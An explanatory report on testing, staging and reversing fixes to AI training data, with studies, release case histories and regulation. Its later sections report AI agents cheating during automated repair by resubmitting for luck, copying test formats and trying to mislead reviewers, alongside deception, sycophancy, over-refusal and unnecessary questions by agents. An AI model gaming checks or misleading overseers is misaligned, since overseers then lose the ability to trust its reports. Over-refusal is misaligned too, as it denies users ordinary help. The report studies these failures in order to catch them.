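Recent studies have counted flips between released versions of language models. These updates change far more than a few training examples, so they can't show what a data edit does, but they do show that a higher average score can hide many new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The newer model scored 2.1 points higher overall, but it got wrong 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that the older model had answered correctly. On school mathematics problems, the same update turned only 31 of 1,196 right answers into wrong ones, so the damage depends heavily on the task.

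A language model can also answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and counted a change only if it was larger than this variation could explain. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Comparing a single answer from each model to each question missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes it did find were not reliable.

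The models also got worse in different subjects. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen3 improved in physics but got worse in law. An update that raised the average score could therefore still have made Llama 3.1 less useful to a physics student, or Qwen3 less useful to a lawyer. Collecting repeated answers removes only the variation within one model, so Cacioli's method can't show how much these results would have changed with a different training seed.

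### Who is likely to lose

People with ambiguous cases are at risk because the model's top two answers are nearly tied, and a small change in the model can reverse them. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) gives this explanation for image classifiers. Sheng and Lu tested it by checking whether the old model had been less confident in the correct answers that the update lost. On MMLU-Pro, the old model was less confident in a lost answer than in a kept one 74–84% of the time, depending on the update. On one set of programming problems, the figure was 44–64%, not much better than guessing. Developers therefore can't find all the people at risk by looking for low confidence.

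Models have less training data to learn from for people with rare cases. If 20 examples cover their situation, deleting ten removes half the evidence, while deleting ten from a group of 20,000 makes almost no difference. A model's answers about rare cases also vary more between training runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of language models trained with different seeds agree less for infrequent words than for frequent ones.

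Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, examined how much image classifiers depend on individual examples. They defined the memorisation of a training example as

(chance of getting it right after training with it) − (chance of getting it right after training without it).

A high memorisation value means that the model doesn't learn the right answer for an example from the rest of the data. Many of the memorised images were unusual but correctly labelled, and they helped the models recognise similar unusual images in the test set. Removing memorised examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

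This creates a problem for data cleaning, because wrong labels also have to be memorised. Self-influence, which Koh and Liang used to find mislabelled emails, measures something close to memorisation, so a rare example with a correct label can look like a label error. In the hospital data, an automatic cleaner might flag the one child who had not been readmitted. Srivastava and colleagues found a related pattern in a credit-risk model. Cases that later flipped had been learned and then forgotten during training about three times as often as cases that stayed right. Earlier research had found that the examples models forget most often tend to be unusual or mislabelled.

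In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2023) applied common automatic methods for handling missing values, outliers and label errors to five datasets. Cleaning was unlikely to reduce accuracy, but it worsened fairness between demographic groups more often than it improved it. The direction often depended on the cleaning method and on how they defined fairness and the groups, so the result isn't a reason to stop cleaning data. But even a large rise in accuracy after cleaning doesn't show whether the model now treats some groups less fairly.

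### Regressions in agents

An agent carries out tasks for a user, so a negative flip can be a wrong action instead of a wrong answer. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam may ask which draft the user means, even when there is only one. Four of the five models they tested asked unnecessary questions for 84–90% of clear requests, and the fifth did so for 36%.

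The developers fine-tuned each model on corrections, mixed with its own replies from episodes that had gone well. The corrections came from a fixed rule that stands in for a human overseer, although human annotators mostly agreed with its verdicts. The developers decided beforehand that a repair would count as failed if it removed more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, meaning those the agent asks when a request is ambiguous.

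The training greatly reduced unnecessary questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, it cut a simulated measure of the overseer's workload by 78% to 86%. But in all three runs, that model asked 11 to 14 fewer legitimate questions. It also asked again after the user had already answered in 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, which the original model never did. Mistral-Nemo-12B failed in one of three runs, where it asked 15 fewer legitimate questions and its repeated questions rose from 8 to 21. The other nine non-Qwen runs passed.

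Restricting the training to the layers that seemed to control the decision solved the problem for Qwen. The same restriction made a Gemma model stop asking questions, even about ambiguous requests. None of the measurements the researchers tried before training predicted which approach would work for which model. The workload measure also treats asking an unnecessary question and acting on an ambiguous request as equally bad, though acting can do more harm. As with the visa slice, results get worse for people with unclear cases while they improve for everyone else.

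*DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often repairs to an agent caused it to fail tasks it had previously completed. The repairs changed components such as the agent's instructions and reference documents, not its training data. The unedited agent completed 31 of 114 customer-service tasks. When a language model chose the repairs, 19.4% of those 31 tasks (about six) then failed, compared with 3.2% (about one) under the paper's own method.

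Results also vary between runs of the same agent. When the unchanged agent was run again, it completed 28.7% of all the tasks, including about 12% of those it had failed before. Those figures imply that about 8 of the 31 tasks it had completed the first time failed on the second run, more than the six (19.4%) that failed after the language model's repairs. The gap between 19.4% and 3.2% may therefore depend more on how often each method left a successful task alone than on how much damage its edits did.

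## Testing a data edit before release

A developer can catch many of the failures described so far before releasing the corrected model. The table lists the steps of a test procedure in order. The studies cited below support individual steps, but none tests the whole sequence.

| Step | What the developer does | Failure it catches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Groups errors by cause, searches with several methods, writes down a testable explanation | Editing examples that share only an artifact with the error | A pass over the training data for each method |
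| Edit | Starts small, varies wording and source, adds counterexamples | Teaching a new shortcut | Writing and checking examples |
| Trial | Retrains with several seeds alongside two controls | Crediting the edit with a change that any retraining could produce | 15 training runs for five seeds |
| Test | Runs four separate test sets | New errors outside the original cases | Building the sets and replacing them once used |
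| Record | Logs every change, its reason and its author | Mistaken or malicious edits | Staff time |

### Diagnosis

Errors that look alike can have different causes, so it helps to group them before searching for training examples. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, treat two errors as having the same cause if the same training examples influence both. Comparing full lists of influence scores would be slow, so their method, InfEmbed, reduces each error to about 100 numbers:

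μ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z),

where M contains 100 directions in which the training loss curves and Λ contains the curvature in each. Apart from its sign, the dot product of two such vectors approximates the influence of one example on the other. A standard clustering algorithm then sorts the errors into slices. The whole process takes about as much compute as ordinary influence functions.

On 1,235 models with planted faults, InfEmbed beat the previous best method in eight of nine combinations of fault and data type. On a second benchmark, it found more of the planted faults than its closest rival (91% against 85%), but its false discovery rate was higher (15% against 7%).

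A test on news articles shows why grouping errors matters. A BERT model misclassified 475 of 7,600 articles, and nine groups of articles, called slices, contained over 90% of these errors. In one slice, the model labelled business stories as world news when they named a country. In another, it labelled stories about technology companies as business instead of science and technology, but the test labels may have been wrong. A developer who edited the training data to fix the second slice could have taught the model to match bad labels.

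InfEmbed can find only faults that appear in the validation data, and a person still has to work out which feature of the retrieved examples matters. When Wang, Adebayo and colleagues added a tag, stripe or blur to the training X-rays of one age group, about 80% of the most harmful examples came from that group, but the ranking did not identify the added mark.

The search should use methods that rely on different information. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately, but agreement between methods based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings and word overlap was low and depended on the task. Running three gradient methods therefore adds less than running one of them with a keyword search and a language-model judge.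 Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their results are right, because some of the agreement in the study came from shared words and quirks of the prompts.

A method that works on one fault can also fail on another. Deleting the preference pairs found by Goodfire's probe reduced one kind of harmful compliance by 63%, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same approach failed on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong.

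Before editing the training data, the developer should write down which feature seems responsible for the error and what result would refute this. Suppose the developer of the chatbot with the ten false-premise questions suspects that the phrase "in what year" prompts it to answer, because nearly every training question containing the phrase has a date as its answer. If the phrase is responsible, removing it from the questions should make the chatbot decline more often. In that example, the chatbot declined 12% of false-premise questions with or without the phrase, so the developer can reject the explanation without retraining.

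Writing down the explanation before seeing the results makes it harder to invent one that fits them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) required this of AI agents that searched for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which the system froze before the agent saw any results.

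### Making the edit

A small edit usually disturbs fewer predictions than a large one, and the developer can enlarge it if it doesn't work. Starting small sometimes requires an extra trial. There is little direct evidence for starting with a small edit, but Chen and colleagues found that larger training sets didn't improve their agents' scores.

New or rewritten examples should vary in wording, so that the model doesn't learn a stock phrase. They should also come from more than one source. In Google DeepMind's experiment, using another model's responses to 89 prompts was enough to increase blackmail.

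The edit should also include examples in which the artifact appears with the opposite label. The agents' best method against deception trained a model to correct false statements in a prompt, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. On its own, this could teach the model to contradict every statement, so the method paired each false statement with a true one in an otherwise identical prompt and trained the model to accept the true one. The method closed 82% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, but it had other components, so the pairs may account for only part of the improvement.

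Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an automatic repair system that generates such counterparts for every fault. For sycophancy, half of its conversations had a user who rejected a correct answer, and half had a user who corrected a mistake. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave in to mistaken users in 5.3% of test conversations and wrongly resisted in 1.1%, on patterns the system had kept out of training. Adding counterparts roughly doubles the number of examples to generate and check.

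### The trial

A full trial with five seeds requires training 15 models: five on the edited data, five on the original data, and five on a matched random control. If the edited data does better than the original data but no better than the random control, the edit may still be useful, but the diagnosis behind it is probably wrong.

This is the expensive step. The retraining experiments in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models were small.

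The errors used to find the training examples to edit shouldn't count in the final test. An edit designed around those errors may fix nothing else, and some of them would disappear without it. If the old model failed on 100 cases that a model trained on the same data gets right 30% of the time, retraining on the unedited data would fix about 30 of them. The developer should divide the known errors before the search, use one part to find the training examples, and save the rest for the final test.

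### Four test sets

For the chatbot, the final test might contain questions like these.

| Test set | Example | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original errors saved from the search | "In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" | The edit didn't fix the fault |
| New cases of the same fault | "Which of Shakespeare's novels is the longest?" | The model learned the wording of the examples |
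| The artifact without the fault | "In what year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize?" | The model learned a new shortcut |
| Unrelated tasks | School mathematics problems | The edit damaged other abilities |

The new cases should come from a different source. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents reduce prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, and scored the team on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark, and on a third the gap grew by 11.9%. Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each team improved the score on its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero.

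The jailbreak experiment also shows why the third set is necessary. A model can score well on harmful requests by refusing almost everything. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. The lowest rate of compliance with harmless requests was 6%, when the required minimum was 58%. Without the over-refusal check, the developer would have chosen one of the worst models for ordinary users.

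Tests of unrelated tasks are often too small to detect moderate damage. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on a test of general ability fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score had to drop by more than about 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. All ten methods they reported passed, even though every one lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

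Comparing the models trained with and without the edit prompt by prompt is more sensitive than comparing their overall scores. If an edit breaks the answers to 30 of 200 prompts and fixes 6, the score falls by 12 points. If breaking and fixing were equally likely, a split at least that bad would occur less than once in 25,000 tries. The developer still needs to train with several random seeds, because results also vary by chance between training runs.

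### What a clean test can rule out

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*.

| Trials with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
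|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail 1% of the time. At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests a day would produce 10,000 failures a day. A model that answers all 60 visa questions from the previous section correctly could still fail on nearly 5% of similar questions.

The trials also have to be independent. If a developer writes ten questions and has a language model paraphrase each one 30 times, the 300 results may contain little more information than the original ten, and ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. Chen and colleagues allowed for this by counting the scenarios behind a set of generated prompts instead of the prompts. The bound applies only to the kind of input tested, so results from 300 polite questions are little evidence of how the model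 will respond to angry ones.

### Overfitting through repeated repair

If the first edit fails, the developer will try another, usually evaluating it on the same test. Suppose 20 edits have no real effect, and chance makes their measured changes vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the 20 will appear to raise the score by about 2.8 points on average.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often this kind of selection accepts changes that don't help. A language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and the system kept the best one if it improved the score on a fixed set of 2,000 cases. The researchers checked every accepted change on 50,000 fresh cases. Across 30 runs, about 19% of accepted changes did not really improve the classifier. The changes were to the classifier's settings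 and features, not its training data, but the same statistical problem applies to data edits.

Requiring each change to pass an ordinary significance test at the 5% level reduced the number of false improvements from 75 to 4. But that test doesn't account for what a developer learns from earlier results. Once a developer has read the failed cases and written an edit to fix them, the edit depends on the test set.

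Sun and colleagues' remedy is to report only whether each change was accepted, and to demand stronger evidence as the search goes on. With one candidate per round and an overall error rate α, the allowance for round *t*, after *p* accepted changes, is

α / [*t*(*t* + 1)(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*)],

where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways the *p* acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds. If α is 0.05, the allowance is 0.0125 in the first round and about 0.000001 in the tenth if two changes have already passed.

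This stricter rule would reject the edit in the previous section that fixed 50 cases and broke 30, even in the first round. An edit with no real benefit would do at least that well about 1.7% of the time, which is low enough to pass an ordinary 5% test but not this one. In the experiment, the stricter rule accepted no false improvements, and final accuracy was nearly the same as with the best alternatives. However, a developer with a test set of a few hundred cases might find that almost no edits pass.

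Reusing a test set often does less harm in practice than the theory allows. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting in Kaggle competitions, where entrants test repeatedly against the same data. When other researchers built new test sets for two standard image datasets, accuracy dropped, but *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on the old sets largely carried over to the new ones. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

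Reusing a test set is probably riskier in repair, because the test sets are smaller and a developer watches several scores at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that, when a leaderboard reveals only the best score so far, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With enough separate criteria, it has to grow with the square root of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. Scores reveal information even about a secret test set. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks.

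A developer should use one test set during development and keep another for the release decision. If the model fails the second set and they study the failures, that set becomes development data and needs replacing.

### Repairs found by AI agents

AI agents can try far more edits than people can, which makes these precautions more important. In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents' best scores came from roughly 150 attempts per fault, so Chen and colleagues warn that those scores are biased upwards.

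For all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and these gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The selected methods also reduced the fault in almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations.

But the top-ranked method wasn't always much better than one from the middle of the ranking. In simulated conversations testing for deception, the original model scored 7.5, where lower is safer. The middle-ranked method scored 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middle-ranked method achieved most of the top-ranked method's gain.

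The agents could change the training objective as well as the data, and many of these repairs were not purely data edits. A comparison on sycophancy suggests that changing the objective mattered more than changing the data.

| What the agents could change | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |
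| Any permitted data, plus a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy's predictions | 18.7% |
| Almost anything | 26.4% |

Each row comes from one search on one small model, so the difference between the first two rows may be due to chance. The scores are also from the benchmarks the agents were optimising rather than unseen ones. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer who has tried many data edits without success may need to change how the model trains.

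In a separate experiment, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, could only create training data. It tested over 50 solutions on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, it brought that model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from the type of audit the agent was trying to improve on, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on unseen tests.

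A3 provides better evidence on that point because it changes only the data mixture and the fine-tuning settings. Its repair clearly transferred to an outside test of sycophancy, reducing the failure rate from 68% to 42% with almost no change on two tests of general knowledge. But 42% is still far above the 5.3% on A3's own test. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a developer who saw only the lower figure might have thought the problem nearly solved.

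### When full retraining costs too much

Few developers can retrain a large model 15 times, but one alternative is to test the edit on a smaller proxy model. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets. Across the datasets, the losses of a model with 57 million parameters were closely correlated with those of a model with 760 million, although the small model used 175 times less compute. An even smaller model, which used 370 times less, was a poor proxy on two question-answering tests.

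Those datasets differed from one another much more than a typical repair changes a dataset. In an experiment closer to repair, Khaddaj and colleagues used attribution scores to predict how a large image model's losses would vary across random subsets of its training data. Scores from the large model itself predicted the losses only weakly, with a correlation of 0.21. Scores from proxy models up to 1,000 times smaller did almost as well, with correlations of at least 0.19.

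Training settings can also reverse a proxy's verdict. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web dataset with a version from which more duplicates had been removed. The original was better at one learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one. For a single training step with learning rate η, the change in validation loss is approximately

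−η*a* + η²*b*/2,

where *a* measures how well the training gradient matches the validation gradient and *b* measures the curvature in the direction of the step. Suppose dataset A has *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, and dataset B has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss more (0.0095 against 0.0079). At 0.1, B does (0.07 against 0.05).

They propose training the proxy with a very small learning rate so that the first term dominates. Across 23 datasets, this raised the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter proxy and a tuned 1-billion-parameter model to above 0.95. This result is about average loss, so it doesn't show that a proxy would reveal a rare fault. A small model may not have the fault. Mohri and colleagues also found that filtering which helped their smallest model limited the performance of larger ones.

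The other alternative is to fine-tune the finished model briefly on the edited examples. This can make an edit look worse or better than it is. When Zhang, Sleight and Benton reused the settings from Qwen on Llama 3.1-8B, its score on MMLU-Pro fell from 46% to 12%. To prevent this, A3 had to devote 85% of the training to ordinary examples, and sycophancy then fell by only a little over two points. Zhang, Sleight and Benton recommend including the examples in the model's general training instead, where they might work better. Even if a short run succeeds, its effects may not last. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

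Proxies and short runs are therefore most useful for rejecting bad edits. A promising edit still needs at least one full-size run and all four test sets. With only one run, the developer can't tell whether a change in the results came from the edit or from the random seed, which is a reason to release the model in stages.

### Recording who changed what

For every changed example, the record should show the old and new versions, the query and method that retrieved it, the suspected feature, and who proposed and approved the change. It should also include failed edits and how many times each test set was used, because any correction for repeated testing depends on those counts.

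Anyone who can edit training data to remove a behaviour can also add one. The Google DeepMind result suggests that such a change could be small and look like a safety improvement. A second person should therefore approve the exact training data, not just a description of it. Chen and colleagues' system used a similar check for code. One automated monitor checked each program against the rules, another checked that the written description matched the program, and any later change to the code cancelled the approval.

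Even with these controls, a later review flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only the resubmissions got near the top of a ranking. The figures cover only AI agents and only the cheating that the review detected, so they don't show how often human staff would misuse the same access. A complete record would let a reviewer look for all three patterns, and keeping the old version of each example makes it possible to undo the edit.

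## Monitoring the corrected system and reversing a bad fix

A corrected model can pass every test and still fail on requests that nobody thought to test. Releasing it in stages exposes fewer people to such a failure, and developers can end the failure sooner if they keep the old model ready to restore.

### Stages of release

The first stage is a shadow run, in which the new model receives copies of real requests but users see only the old model's answers. The developer can compare the two models on current traffic, including odd and badly worded requests, without exposing anyone to a new error. But the developer can't see how users would react to the new answers or how a conversation would have continued, because users are replying to the old model. An agent in a shadow run mustn't send emails or change records, so the developer sees what it would have tried but not the consequences.

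Next, the developer gives the new model to a small, randomly chosen share of users, and can then see their complaints, repeated questions and long conversations. Rare faults may still not appear for weeks. A full release would expose them sooner, but everyone would be using the model when they appear.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, 2% of them from one slice, and the edit breaks 5% of the requests in that slice.

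| Stage | Slice requests the new model answers per day | Extra errors that users see per day |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run on all traffic | 2,000 | 0 |
| 1% of users | 20 | 1 |
| 10% of users | 200 | 10 |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 100 |

If the new model serves 1% of users, the fault causes one extra error a day on average, and none on about 36% of days. If the old model was already wrong on 10% of slice requests, the developer has to tell three errors a day from two. An ordinary significance test would need about 320 slice requests, or 16 days of traffic, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and somebody would have to check every answer. If only one in 50 affected users complains, the first complaint about the new fault will take about 50 days to arrive.

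### Replayed requests and targeted tests

A developer can replay old requests instead of waiting for new ones. A month of logs from this service contains 60,000 requests from the slice. A fault that affects one slice request in 10,000 would show up about six times in the replay, whereas the 1% release would take about 500 days to produce one case.

The developer can't read all 60,000 answers, but can concentrate on those where the two models disagree. Suppose they disagree on 160 of the slice's 2,000 daily requests, and in 100 of these the old model was right and the new model is wrong. A random sample of 50 disagreements would include about 31 of these new errors, compared with two or three in a random sample of 50 from all the new model's answers on the slice.

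Replaying logged conversations has limits too. People who learned that the old model couldn't help them may have stopped asking, so their requests would be missing from the logs. The logged conversations also include the old model's replies, which the new model might not have given. And the logs contain personal information, so the developer needs permission to keep and reuse them.

Targeted tests can fill some of these gaps. The developer writes cases with known answers, especially for rare slices, and regularly runs them on the live system. Testing the live system matters because it includes instructions, filters and other software that may have been absent from tests before release.

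### What to watch

No single measurement catches every kind of failure.

| Signal | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the old and new models | Changed answers, even when nobody knows the right one | Errors that both models make |
| Error rate in each slice | Harm to a small group | Errors in answers that nobody checks |
| Refusal rate in each slice | Over-refusal after a safety repair | Bad answers that aren't refusals |
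| Complaints and corrections | Faults nobody thought to test | Faults that users enjoy or don't notice |
| Tests for the original fault | The fault coming back | The same fault in an unfamiliar form |

Even retraining on unedited data changes some answers, so the developer should compare the disagreement rate with the rate that such retraining produces. A falling refusal rate can mean fewer refusals of harmless requests or more compliance with harmful ones, so the developer should measure refusals separately for each.

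### Thresholds and the power to stop

The developer should decide in advance which results will stop the release. Otherwise, a team that wants its fix to succeed can explain away each bad result as it arrives.

Thresholds for small slices are hard to set. In the 1% release, the developer might stop if the slice produces five or more errors in a day. That would happen by chance on about 4% of days at the old error rate of 10%, and on only 17% of days at the new rate of 15%. Counting over two weeks works better. With 280 slice requests in that time, a limit of 38 errors has about a 3% chance of a false alarm and a 77% chance of detecting the fault. But two weeks is a long time to leave a harmful fault in place, which is another reason to run the replay first.

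The threshold should also depend on how severe the harm is. If clumsy answers become slightly more common, the team can wait for more data before acting, but one confirmed case of dangerous medical advice may be enough to stop the release.

Someone on duty has to be able to stop the release without asking the team that made the fix. A false alarm delays the release, but the team can resume it after investigating. The person on duty should also be able to act on a concern that hasn't been quantified.

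### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows what can go wrong when a company discounts such concerns. The case is useful because OpenAI described both the release and its reversal. But it was a general training update rather than an influence-guided repair, so it can't show how often data edits fail.

After the update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the company had combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.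 OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the new model's results were generally positive, both on fixed sets of test questions and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They worried mainly about tone and style, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the model because the users who tried it had liked it.

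The A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and people may rate a flattering answer highly. A larger sample wouldn't have fixed this weakness. If users like a fault, a staged release can make the faulty model look better.

The release took about a day, from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. After two days of monitoring, it was clear by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the first account, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach a great many people.

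OpenAI then said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations

These are commitments, so they don't show that the changes work. But the first addresses the decision that went wrong. The company followed the favourable measurements, so better measurements alone wouldn't have helped.

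### A habit that came back

The goblin habit is a closer case because OpenAI filtered the training data as well as removing the reward signal behind the habit. However, it found the examples to filter with a keyword search rather than influence estimates.

OpenAI nearly missed the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few of these mentions asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in the check. Use of both words had risen, but the overall level didn't look alarming.

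The problem was much clearer in one slice of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times as high as in the rest of ChatGPT.

Mentions fell after OpenAI retired that personality in March 2026, which could have made the problem look solved. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the personality but had started training before the repair. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Developers therefore have to keep testing later models for a repaired fault, including any that were already in training when they made the repair. OpenAI doesn't report how much the data filter reduced the habit, so the case is stronger evidence for the value of monitoring than for the value of the filter.

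### Keeping the old model and the old data

A developer can reverse a release quickly only if the old model still exists and enough computers are available to run it. The saved version should include the instructions, filters and software it ran with, because old parameters may behave differently under new instructions.

Reversing a fix also restores the original error. In the earlier example, where an edit fixed 50 cases and broke 30, reversing it makes the 30 work again but breaks the 50. If the original error was dangerous, the developer may need to add a temporary filter for it before switching back.

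The developer also needs the old data, because if the faulty edit stays in the dataset, the next model will be trained on it too. The old data also lets the developer undo only part of an edit, for example by restoring the examples deleted from one slice while keeping a corrected label elsewhere.

Answers from the faulty model can also contaminate later training data. OpenAI describes how rewarded answers containing creature words could enter the data for supervised fine-tuning, which would make the next model more likely to use those words. After a reversal, the developer should therefore find the faulty model's outputs and keep any unchecked ones out of future training sets.

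Some effects of a bad fix remain after the developer restores the old model. An agent may have sent a message or deleted a file, and a person may have acted on bad advice. Records of which model answered each request let the developer find and contact the people affected.

### US rules for medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers of AI devices can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, they can make those changes without a new application for each one.

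The FDA's advice on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan contain three parts: the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA (2025) now lists an August 2025 version, which has the same three parts, as final. The advice isn't binding, but according to the 2024 text, departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

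The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. Suppose the test allows an update to lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity, the share of real cases that the device detects. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lose ten points without failing a test. If it compared them only with the original, an update could undo all the earlier improvements and still pass.

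If a change fails the criteria set in advance and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the plan should require the manufacturer to record the failure and leave the change out. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles a relabelling repair. A manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer for each patient). The manufacturer would need a new application, even though the plan included the change itself. Correcting labels by a method that isn't in the plan could also require a new application.

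The FDA also lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including how to decide which data to remove, how to prevent malicious additions or deletions, how to detect worse performance in groups of patients, and whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version. Another question is whether the manufacturer will rerun past patients' data on the updated model, as in the replay test, and tell patients about clinically meaningful differences.

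These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can specify in advance, so they may be harder to use for open-ended medical chatbots. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to high-risk systems, including some used in hiring. Before selling such a system, the provider must check whether it meets these requirements, a process called a conformity assessment.

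Article 3(23) of the Act, as published in 2024, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a modification. For systems that keep learning after release, it exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment.

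A data edit isn't automatically a substantial modification. Correcting a few labels might leave compliance unaffected, while an unplanned edit that made a hiring system much less accurate for one group could plausibly qualify. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a company that substantially modifies a third party's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations.

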